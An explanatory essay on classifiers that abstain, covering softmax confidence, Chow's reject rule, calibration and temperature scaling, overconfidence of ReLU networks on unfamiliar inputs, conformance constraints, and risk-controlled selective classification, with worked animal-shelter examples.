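# Systems that abstain when constraints fail, compared with overconfident neural networks

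## Answering, abstaining and the cost of each

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or identify a scanned mark as a letter of the alphabet. Many classifiers are neural networks, programs with many numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A standard network of this kind cannot abstain. It returns a class for any input in the right format, along with a number from 0 to 1 that people usually read as the network's confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, counts always returning a prediction as a drawback, because every model meets some inputs on which its prediction is likely to be wrong.

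The alternative is to abstain, which means declining to answer instead of giving a best guess. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings when working out how a machine should read characters.

Suppose an animal shelter uses a program to sort photographs of new arrivals into cats and dogs, and someone uploads a picture of a cactus by mistake (the cactus comes from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024)). A plain classifier returns "cat" or "dog" because those are its only outputs. A program that can abstain might first check a few constraints, which are stated rules it can test, such as that the picture shows exactly one animal and that the arrival date on the form is no earlier than the date of birth. The cactus picture breaks the first rule, so the program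 returns "constraint violated". If a photograph is too dark to show which animal is in it, the program could return "insufficient data", meaning that it lacks facts about this particular animal.

Of those two constraints, only the date comparison can be checked exactly. Checking whether a picture contains an animal requires another image classifier, which makes its own errors, so an abstaining system is only as dependable as its checks.

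### From scores to confidence

The confidence number usually comes from a formula named softmax. For each class i the network computes a raw score sᵢ, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in class i = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. If the shelter's network scores a photograph 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", softmax gives 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "cat".

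But scores of 12 and 10 also give 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −8 and −10, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. If low scores on both classes are a sign that the picture resembles neither animal, softmax discards that information. When a picture shows a cat and a dog together, the network may detect both clearly, but the two outputs must still add up to 1. The result of 0.5 and 0.5 is the same as if the network couldn't tell which animal was in the picture.

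Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two predictions by a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified one photograph correctly with a softmax confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the other with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which preserves their overall level, was much higher for the first photograph (32.49) than for the second (14.08). One hand-picked pair proves little, but across the whole test set this quantity also tended to be lower when the true class ranked lower.

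Softmax produces numbers that have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they match how often the network is right, so this has to be measured. A confidence of 0.9 is a probability of being right only if answers with that confidence are right nine times in ten. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, which researchers have often found in image classifiers.

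Softmax confidence has some value for detecting images unlike anything in the training set. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) measured how well it separates them from familiar images. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, softmax confidence is lower for the unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset and the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points to the softmax result. The tests used standard benchmarks without images altered to fool the network, so the result is encouraging only for ordinary conditions.

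### The four outcomes

A system that can abstain may answer correctly, answer wrongly, abstain when its answer would have been wrong (a justified abstention), or abstain when its answer would have been right (a needless abstention). In an example with invented figures, the network at the shelter would classify 930 of 1,000 photographs correctly if it answered every time. With a confidence threshold, it abstains on 100 of the 1,000.

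| | The network's best guess is right | The network's best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system answers** | 870 right answers | 30 wrong answers |
| **The system abstains** | 60 needless abstentions | 40 justified abstentions |

Two ratios summarise such a table. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered inputs, here 30 out of 900, or 3.3%, compared with 7% for the network without a threshold. Selective prediction means answering only the inputs whose confidence score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage and selective risk. A system can easily score well on one ratio alone. For example, it can achieve a selective risk of zero by answering only a single very easy question.

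In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an imaginary one that ranks all its correct guesses above all its wrong ones. With that ranking, a network that is right 93% of the time could answer up to 93% of the inputs without error. The shelter's system makes 30 errors even at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to several causes, including inherently ambiguous inputs, a network too weak for the task, and confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order.

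Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It does not ensure that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A network that was right about 93% of the shelter's photographs and gave every one a confidence of 0.93 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which photographs to decline. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that choosing which cases to drop requires only a sensible ranking, so softmax confidence can serve that purpose even where it fails as a probability. The usual calibration methods rescale the scores but leave their order nearly unchanged, which is why Rabanser and Papernot find that they do little to close the gap.

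Both properties depend on the inputs a network receives as well as on the network itself. Under distribution shift, the inputs met in use differ from those used for training or calibration. If the shelter buys a night camera or starts taking in rabbits, a figure of 3.3% measured on last year's photographs may no longer hold. Hendrickx and colleagues mention broken sensors and gradual drift as sources of such inputs.

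Needless abstentions are the hardest of the four outcomes to detect. Wrong answers tend to come to light eventually, but an abstention leaves no answer to compare with the truth, so counting needless abstentions requires a record of what the system would have answered. One measure in the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues counts right answers and justified abstentions as successes. On that measure, the shelter's system scores 91%, and the same network with no threshold scores 93%. This makes abstaining look worse, but the measure counts a needless abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, and at most shelters or hospitals a wrong answer is worse.

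### Chow's rule

Assigning an explicit penalty to each outcome leads to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Highleyman (1962) had already summarized the assumptions and credited Chow with the general solution. The assumptions are that a right answer carries no penalty, a rejection carries some penalty, and an error carries a larger one.

Let E be the cost of a wrong answer, A the cost of abstaining, and p the probability that the system's best guess is right. Answering costs E with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. Abstaining costs A whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when

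(1 − p) × E < A, which rearranges to p > 1 − A/E.

At exactly the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that Chow's 1970 paper dealt only with the case E = 1, where an abstention cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. Later authors extended the rule to arbitrary costs. If abstaining costs as much as an error, the threshold drops to zero and the system should always answer. With two classes, it should always answer whenever A is at least half of E, because the likelier class already has a probability of at least one half.

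Suppose the shelter's staff need 50 minutes to correct a wrong ward placement and 2 minutes to check a photograph themselves. With E = 50 and A = 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. For a photograph with p = 0.98, the expected correction time is 1 minute if the system answers, so it should answer. At p = 0.90 the expected correction time is 5 minutes, so the system should decline, even though its guess would be right nine times out of ten.

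When errors take up a lot of time, the rule therefore recommends many abstentions in cases where the answer would have turned out to be right. These times also change the comparison for the 1,000 photographs. Without a threshold, the 70 errors take up 3,500 minutes, while with one, the 30 errors and 100 abstentions take up 1,700.

All of this assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.97 to each photograph in a group but is right on only 85% of them. That confidence is above the threshold of 0.96, so answering appears to lose an average of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 minutes per photograph, less than the 2 minutes lost by abstaining. Answering actually loses an average of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 minutes, which is 5.5 minutes more than abstaining.

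With these figures, underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence. Declining a case the system was certain to get right wastes 2 minutes at most, while answering one it was certain to get wrong wastes 48. I think this difference is the main practical reason to worry about overconfidence in particular.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues also call the rule inappropriate for confidence scores that come from data, as nearly all do in practice. An engineer can instead choose the threshold by testing it on labelled cases kept out of training. If answers given with 0.97 confidence are right 85% of the time, the threshold has to go up. This works only to the extent that right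 answers score higher than wrong ones. If the wrong answers have the highest scores, any threshold that removes them also removes the right ones.

The costs can be as uncertain as the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting them for an autopilot that disengages while driving. Franc and colleagues add that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units, so that one cost cannot be meaningfully divided by the other. Their paper considers two ways around this. One is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, and the other is to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, a cut-off on the expected cost of answering, except that some cases exactly at the cut-off may have to be decided at random.

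The cost A also depends on what happens after the system abstains. In a handover, the system passes the declined case to a person or another system, and A is small only if a competent recipient is available. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) study handovers in which a language model chooses between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They report that current models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt problems they cannot solve.

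### Reasons to abstain

A low p does not tell anyone why the system is unsure, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An input can be ambiguous, like the handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7 that Pearce and colleagues give as an example. More training examples will not resolve this, because the image doesn't show which digit was meant. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity" more broadly, to include patterns too complex for the chosen type of model. In those cases, a more flexible model could help.

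A network may lack relevant training data. If the digit network is shown a photograph of a shirt, the picture may be clear, but the network has never been trained on clothing. "Insufficient data" here refers to training examples, and collecting more of them is a remedy. Hendrickx and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier cannot detect such novelty because it learns to separate the classes but does not learn which inputs are common. The results of Pearce and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong for deep networks, at least on the standard image benchmarks.

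Finally, the facts given about a case can be contradictory or incomplete. If the shelter's form says a kitten arrived in March and was born that May, more training on photographs won't correct the error. If the form leaves out the date of birth, many ages fit the remaining facts. In both situations the problem is in the case itself, and "insufficient data" would mean that someone has to supply or correct a fact. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist, can prove that the facts contradict each other, which a confidence score cannot do. In *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues note that it is hard to use a model's confidence to express whether a question has an answer at all.

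The same survey also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, but they belong in a separate category. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may have the correct recipe with p close to 1, and under Chow's rule, which assigns losses to right and wrong answers, it would answer. It refuses because a correct answer could help someone do harm. A count that mixes the two kinds of refusal therefore doesn't show how well a system recognises the questions it would get wrong.

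## Image classifiers that are confident about unfamiliar inputs

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer networks no longer did. They compared a 5-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

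### Expected calibration error

A single answer is either right or wrong, so nobody can check a confidence of 0.8 on one photograph. Guo and colleagues sorted each network's answers into 15 bins by confidence, and in each bin compared the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

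ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose the animal shelter's network, which classifies 930 of 1,000 photographs correctly, gives answers that fall into two bins. The first bin has 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.99, of which 776 (97%) are right. The second has 200 answers with an average confidence of 0.87, of which 154 (77%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, or 3.6%. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so an underconfident network could have the same ECE. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

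Guo and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on six image datasets and four document datasets. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and it reached 16.53% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. It was only 0.44% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs from Google Street View. But the network misclassified only 1.98% of those photographs, and the ratio of ECE to error rate was about the same as elsewhere.

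Their explanation starts with the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For each training example, the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the answer was already right. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further mainly by raising its confidence. This does no harm on the training examples, but the network is equally confident on new photographs, where its answers are often wrong. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test photographs rose in the later stages while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more photographs correctly.

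Larger networks can take this process further. ECE grew when Guo and colleagues made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they added batch normalization, which standardises the signals passing between layers and makes deep networks easier to train. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, but by 2017 engineers had largely stopped using much of it. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these factors caused the changes in calibration.

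### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best in their tests is also the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

confidence in class i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T)

Suppose a network with three classes gives scores of 4, 1 and 0. Dividing them by T = 1 leaves them unchanged, so their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the top class gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top class gets about 0.74. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is largest, so the network chooses the same class and its accuracy stays the same.

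An engineer finds T after training, by choosing the value that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training. Guo and colleagues needed only a fraction of a second for this. Some of their results:

| Images | Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
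| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a table of weights, which has more than 10,000 numbers for CIFAR-100, all fitted on 5,000 photographs. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. The success of a single temperature suggests that these networks were overconfident in a fairly uniform way.

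The correction is most useful to someone who wants to treat the confidence as a probability, as in Chow's rule. Like other rescaling methods, it does little to help a classifier choose which photographs to decline.

These figures describe networks designed between 1998 and 2017, and the ECE of a current image classifier could be quite different. Temperature scaling remains in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that classify inputs instead of generating text, calls it the simplest and most effective correction for a trained network. The guide also credits Guo and colleagues with showing that transformers can become overconfident, but the 2017 tests did not include any transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many image models.

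### Far from the training data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used for training, fitting T and testing all come from the same distribution. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when this assumption fails, a very common type of network can be almost certain about inputs unlike anything in its training data.

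The result concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged, so each unit is either off or on. As long as no unit switches, each raw score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. The on–off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula, so the network is piecewise linear. The number of regions is finite because the network has finitely many units.

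Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α moves the input away from zero along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of each class k is α × gₖ + aₖ, where gₖ and aₖ are constant. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest gₖ rises relative to every other score at a constant rate, so its softmax confidence approaches 1.

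Suppose that in the last region the shelter's network scores "dog" at 0.5α + 1 and "cat" at 0.3α + 2, so "dog" leads by 0.2α − 1. At α = 10 the lead is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At α = 30 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. The confidence reaches 0.9999 at α = 50, even though the input has not become more like a dog.

Dividing the lead by a temperature T doesn't stop the confidence from approaching 1, because the lead grows without limit. With T = 2, the confidence at α = 50 drops to 0.989, but by α = 100 it is back at 0.9999. Doubling the temperature roughly doubles the distance needed to reach the same confidence. To hold the confidence down everywhere, T would have to grow with the distance from the training data. A single very high temperature for all inputs would also flatten the confidence on ordinary photographs. Hein and colleagues add that rejecting low-confidence inputs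 doesn't help either, because inputs far from the training data have high confidence.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, and a normally trained network seems unlikely to violate it. The result does not hold for radial basis function networks, which they also analyse. In these networks, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump approaches zero, so the scores become nearly equal and the network assigns about the same confidence to each class.

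The paper acknowledges a more serious limitation for images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so multiplying them by an ever larger α eventually produces an invalid image. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values. Across networks trained on four datasets, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% to 99.9% of the images. The theorem doesn't cover these images, but the same method still produced many valid images on which the networks were overconfident.

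### When the inputs change

Distribution shift can also make a network overconfident on inputs much closer to its training data. Suppose that the shelter's network gives many daytime photographs a lead of 4 for the top class, which softmax turns into a confidence of 0.98, and that 88% of these answers are right. A temperature of 2 halves the lead and lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. Then the shelter installs a night camera, and only 70% of the answers are right for its photographs with a lead of 4, but the confidence is still 0.88. Lowering it to 0.70 would require a temperature of about 4.7, which the staff could find only by labelling a set of night photographs.

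Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and then tested it on the house numbers from SVHN. On CIFAR-10 test photographs, the network was right 91.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.9%. On the house numbers, its average confidence was 80.0%, even though every answer was wrong because none of the ten classes is a digit.

The network was less confident on the house numbers, but confidence was still a poor way to filter them out. In a random pair of one CIFAR-10 photograph and one house number, the house number has the lower confidence 85% of the time, which is within the range that Pearce and colleagues found for softmax. However, a threshold low enough for the network to answer 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also lets it answer 78% of the house numbers.

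### Training with noise

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by changing how the network is trained. They made half of every training batch out of noise images and penalised the network for being confident about any of them. A stronger version of the method searched near each noise image for the variation that produced the highest confidence, and trained the network on that one. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training and with the stronger method.

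| Inputs | Ordinary training | Training with the worst noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The method did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the share of house numbers that received an answer fell from 78% to 12%. However, the method brought no improvement on photographs of other everyday things. This is a considerable weakness, because a classifier in use is more likely to receive an ordinary photograph of something outside its classes than coloured static. The theorem also still applied. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but scaling an input far enough still produced that confidence.

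A more recent study from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) uses noise only before the real training begins. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", online on 9 April 2026, and KAIST announced the study in a press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*. Cheon and Paik (2024) had described the method in a preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*.

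Cheon and Paik found that a network with random weights, the usual starting point for training, already favours some classes and gives them high confidence, even though its accuracy is no better than chance. In the warm-up, they train the network on random noise with random labels, drawing new noise and labels at every step. Because there is no pattern to learn, the best the network can do with ten classes is to give each a probability of about 10%, and its confidence falls to that level. Training on real photographs then begins from this state.

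Cheon and Paik tested the method on networks with two to six layers, using between 500 and 32,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Without the warm-up, overconfidence was worst in deep networks with little training data, which fits what Guo and colleagues had found about network size. The warm-up reduced the calibration error in every combination, most clearly where the error had been largest. For six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs, it left a difference between average confidence and accuracy that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Accuracy also rose. When these networks were shown images of house numbers, their confidence was closer to the 10% expected from guessing than that of networks without the warm-up, and it better separated the house numbers from familiar photographs.

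The Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* reports that such models were better able to respond with "I do not know". In the preprint, however, the network still chooses one of its ten classes for every input, only with lower confidence. It can't abstain unless someone adds a confidence threshold.

It is uncertain how far the result extends. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used relatively simple tasks and small networks and did not test real applications, though they are confident that larger models would behave the same way. Their networks also use ReLUs, so the argument of Hein and colleagues should apply to them. A warm-up changes the initial weights, but the trained network is still piecewise linear. Although it may well be less confident about house numbers, its confidence should again approach 1 for inputs far enough from the training data.

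In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) also use noise as a remedy, but they leave the trained network unchanged and train an additional model with noise to estimate the network's uncertainty. They report that this method consistently outperforms earlier approaches on a range of benchmarks, and take the result as evidence that the gap between confidence and reliability still needs closing.

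### Checking the input with conformance constraints

All of these methods look for signs of an unfamiliar input in a model's output. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that checks the input instead, without using the model. The program searches the training data for arithmetic relationships that hold almost exactly and turns them into "conformance constraints". When a new input violates these constraints, the program warns that the model's prediction may be unreliable.

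The main example from Fariha and colleagues is a linear regression, which uses a weighted sum of the input numbers to predict how late a flight will arrive. They trained it only on daytime flights. For these flights, with all times in the same time zone, the arrival time minus the departure time minus the duration should be close to zero. A flight in their data that left at 14:30, arrived at 18:20 and lasted 230 minutes gives exactly zero. Other flights differ from zero by a few minutes because of small errors in the records, so the constraint allows a narrow range around zero.

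Another flight left at 22:30 and arrived at 06:10 after 458 minutes. The data contain no arrival date, so the program counts both times from midnight and gets 370 − 1,350 − 458 = −1,438 minutes, almost a full day off. The flight is normal, but it violates the constraint, which held in the training data only because someone had left out the overnight flights. Here a violation means the data are insufficient because training examples are missing.

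The model goes wrong on overnight flights for a related reason. On daytime flights, the arrival time equals the departure time plus the duration, so a formula that uses the arrival time can fit the training data as well as one that uses the departure time and duration. On an overnight flight, the arrival time and that sum differ by 1,440 minutes. Fariha and colleagues call an input unsafe when two functions that agree on all the training data disagree on that input.

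To find the constraints, the program looks for weighted sums of the columns that vary as little as possible across the training data. It does this with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most and least. Analysts usually keep the directions with the most variation and discard the rest, but here the discarded ones are the useful ones. A sum that hardly varies in training is a relationship that a model may have come to depend on. In the flight data, the program found

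0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0

This combines the rule about times with a second rule, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile. The program sets each constraint's permitted range from the training data and gives more weight to constraints with less variation.

Fariha and colleagues learned the constraints from 5.4 million rows of flight data from 2008. They scored how strongly new flights violated the constraints and compared this with the errors of the delay model:

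| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error of the delay model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New daytime flights | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| Overnight flights | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| Mixture of both | 8.87% | 38.60 |

In a sample of 1,000 flights from the mixture, every flight with a high violation also had a large prediction error. A few flights with very low violations also had large errors. The check can only detect unusual inputs, and a model can also be wrong about an ordinary flight.

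The result is impressive, but the example suits the method very well, because Fariha and colleagues chose a split of the data that breaks one strong linear relationship and a linear model that could depend on it. The program uses no information about the model, so it can raise a false alarm when the model ignores the broken relationship. In its basic form, it finds only linear relationships between numerical columns, so it can miss others. Fariha and colleagues prove that an ideal constraint would identify exactly the unsafe inputs, but they don't claim that their program always finds that constraint.

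Another experiment examined the effect of noise on a different dataset, in which a classifier had to identify 15 people from the motion sensors they wore. The classifier was trained on readings from people lying, sitting and standing, and readings from people walking and running were then added to the test data. As more were added, constraint violations increased and accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.99 between the violations and the loss of accuracy. To simulate noise, some walking and running readings were mixed into the training data. This loosened the constraints, so fewer test readings violated them, and it made the classifier more accurate on the test data. The violations still tracked the loss of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82.

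But this "noise" consisted of useful examples of the activities in the test. A faulty sensor would presumably loosen the constraints in the same way without teaching the classifier anything about walking, so there would be fewer warnings but the same errors. The experiment does not cover that case.

There is also no obvious way to apply the method to photographs. Each column in a flight record has a fixed meaning, such as arrival time. But the top left pixel of a photograph may show a cat's ear, a wall or the sky, so there is little reason to expect constraints on simple sums of pixel values to hold for all pictures of cats and dogs and fail for a picture of a cactus.

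## An image classifier with a guaranteed error rate

Simple constraints on pixels help little with photographs, so a photograph classifier that abstains usually has to use its confidence scores to decide when. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a way to choose a threshold for those scores that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on the photographs the classifier answers below a limit the user picks.

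The method works on a trained network without changing its weights. It uses the network's confidence only to rank photographs, so overconfidence does not invalidate the guarantee. A poor ranking doesn't either, but it reduces the number of photographs the system can classify.

### Finding the threshold

The user provides labelled images that played no part in training, the highest acceptable selective risk, and a small probability with which the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

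1. It runs the network on the held-out images and sorts them by confidence.
2. It takes the confidence of the middle image as a trial threshold and counts the errors among the images at or above it.
3. From this count it calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk, which is the error rate the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar images.
4. If the bound is below the user's limit, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each trial halves the remaining range, so 1,000 images take 10 trials.
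5. It returns the last threshold along with its bound. If the scores rank the images very badly, this bound can be far from the limit, so the user has to check it.

The bound in step 3 allows for luck. Suppose the animal shelter has 1,000 labelled photographs, and at a trial threshold the system answers 600 of them and gets 6 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but a less accurate system could also have made only 6 errors on these photographs.

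| True error rate | Chance of 6 or fewer errors in 600 answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 1.5% | 20% |
| 1.96% | 5% |
| 2.6% | 0.5% |

The algorithm finds the error rate b at which this chance equals the permitted probability of failure. For 5%, it solves

Σⱼ₌₀⁶ C(600, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)⁶⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(600, j) is the number of ways to choose j photographs out of 600. The solution is about 1.96%, so the shelter can promise an error rate of about 2%, twice what it observed. Statisticians call this a bound at 95% confidence, which has nothing to do with the network's confidence in its answers.

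But the figure of 1.96% is valid only if the staff chose this threshold before looking at the labels. If they searched over ten thresholds, any of the ten could look good by luck, so the algorithm gives each one a tenth of the permitted 5%. This raises the error rate the shelter can guarantee to about 2.6%, as the last row of the table shows.

Even if the system makes no errors, it must be tested on enough photographs to support the guarantee. With ten trials, the shelter could promise an error rate of at most 2% only if the system had answered at least 263 held-out photographs without an error. Promising 0.1% would require more than 5,000.

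### Results on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, using about 25,000 images to choose thresholds and another 25,000 to check them. They allowed a 0.1% probability of failure. Their best-known result limits top-5 error to 2%, where an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, the better of their two networks.

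| Error limit | Coverage, one guess | Test error, one guess | Coverage, five guesses | Test error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% | not tested | not tested |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.51% | not tested | not tested |

The test error stayed below the limit in every row. However, a list of five classes doesn't help much if someone needs one answer, and with a single guess the network answered only about a quarter of the images under the 2% limit. The share of images answered depends heavily on the task. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another network answered 78.6% of the photographs while staying within a 1% limit.

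The published bounds look tighter than the published equation allows. For the 2% limit on top-5 error, ResNet-50 was wrong on 1.81% of the roughly 14,800 images it accepted in the set used to choose the threshold. With the 0.1% failure probability divided among 15 trials, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, but the paper reports 2.0%. The threshold still kept the error on the test images within the limit, but applying the equation strictly would have required a somewhat higher threshold, which would have lowered coverage.

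The 99.9% is the probability that the held-out images were representative enough for the bound to hold, not the probability that a given photograph is classified correctly. The bound limits the average error rate over all accepted images, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of image than for others.

The proof also requires that the held-out images and the images in use come from the same distribution. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) observes that shifts often cause systematic errors, and presents abstention as a promising way to keep classifiers usable despite them. But a shift can also make the ranking that abstention depends on less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, selective accuracy fell further below what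 a perfect ranking would have achieved.

### Risk–coverage curves

A guarantee describes one threshold, while a risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible coverage. An engineer can use the curve to compare thresholds or two confidence scores for the same network. To draw it, the engineer sorts labelled images from highest to lowest confidence, accepts them one at a time, and after each one records the error rate among the images accepted so far. The one-guess columns of the ImageNet table give four points on such a curve.

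With a perfect ranking, the error curve would stay at zero until all the network's right answers had been included. At 96.1% coverage, ResNet-50 was right on 75.5% of the images it answered, or about 73% of all test images. It could therefore have answered at least that many without error if the ranking had been perfect. Its actual error rate was already 9.9% at 65% coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used these curves to compare softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout. With dropout, the engineer runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some units each time, and treats variation in the output as a sign of uncertainty. On the CIFAR datasets the two curves were almost identical. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage and with one guess per image, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout, even though dropout takes more computation.

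Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it. A lower area can mean only that the network is more accurate overall, so one common measure subtracts the area under the ideal curve for a network of the same accuracy. Two curves can still score the same on this measure when one is better at 50% coverage and the other at 95%. A hospital with staff to check only 5% of its images needs the curve that is better at 95%.

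### Calibration and ranking

A perfectly calibrated network can be useless for selection. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, its confidence scores give no basis for choosing which photographs to drop. Its risk–coverage curve is flat because dropping photographs at random does not change the error rate.

A badly calibrated network can be excellent at selecting which of its answers to accept. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time, and gives each right answer a confidence of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. Its average confidence is about 0.98, far above its accuracy, but a threshold of 0.97 still accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

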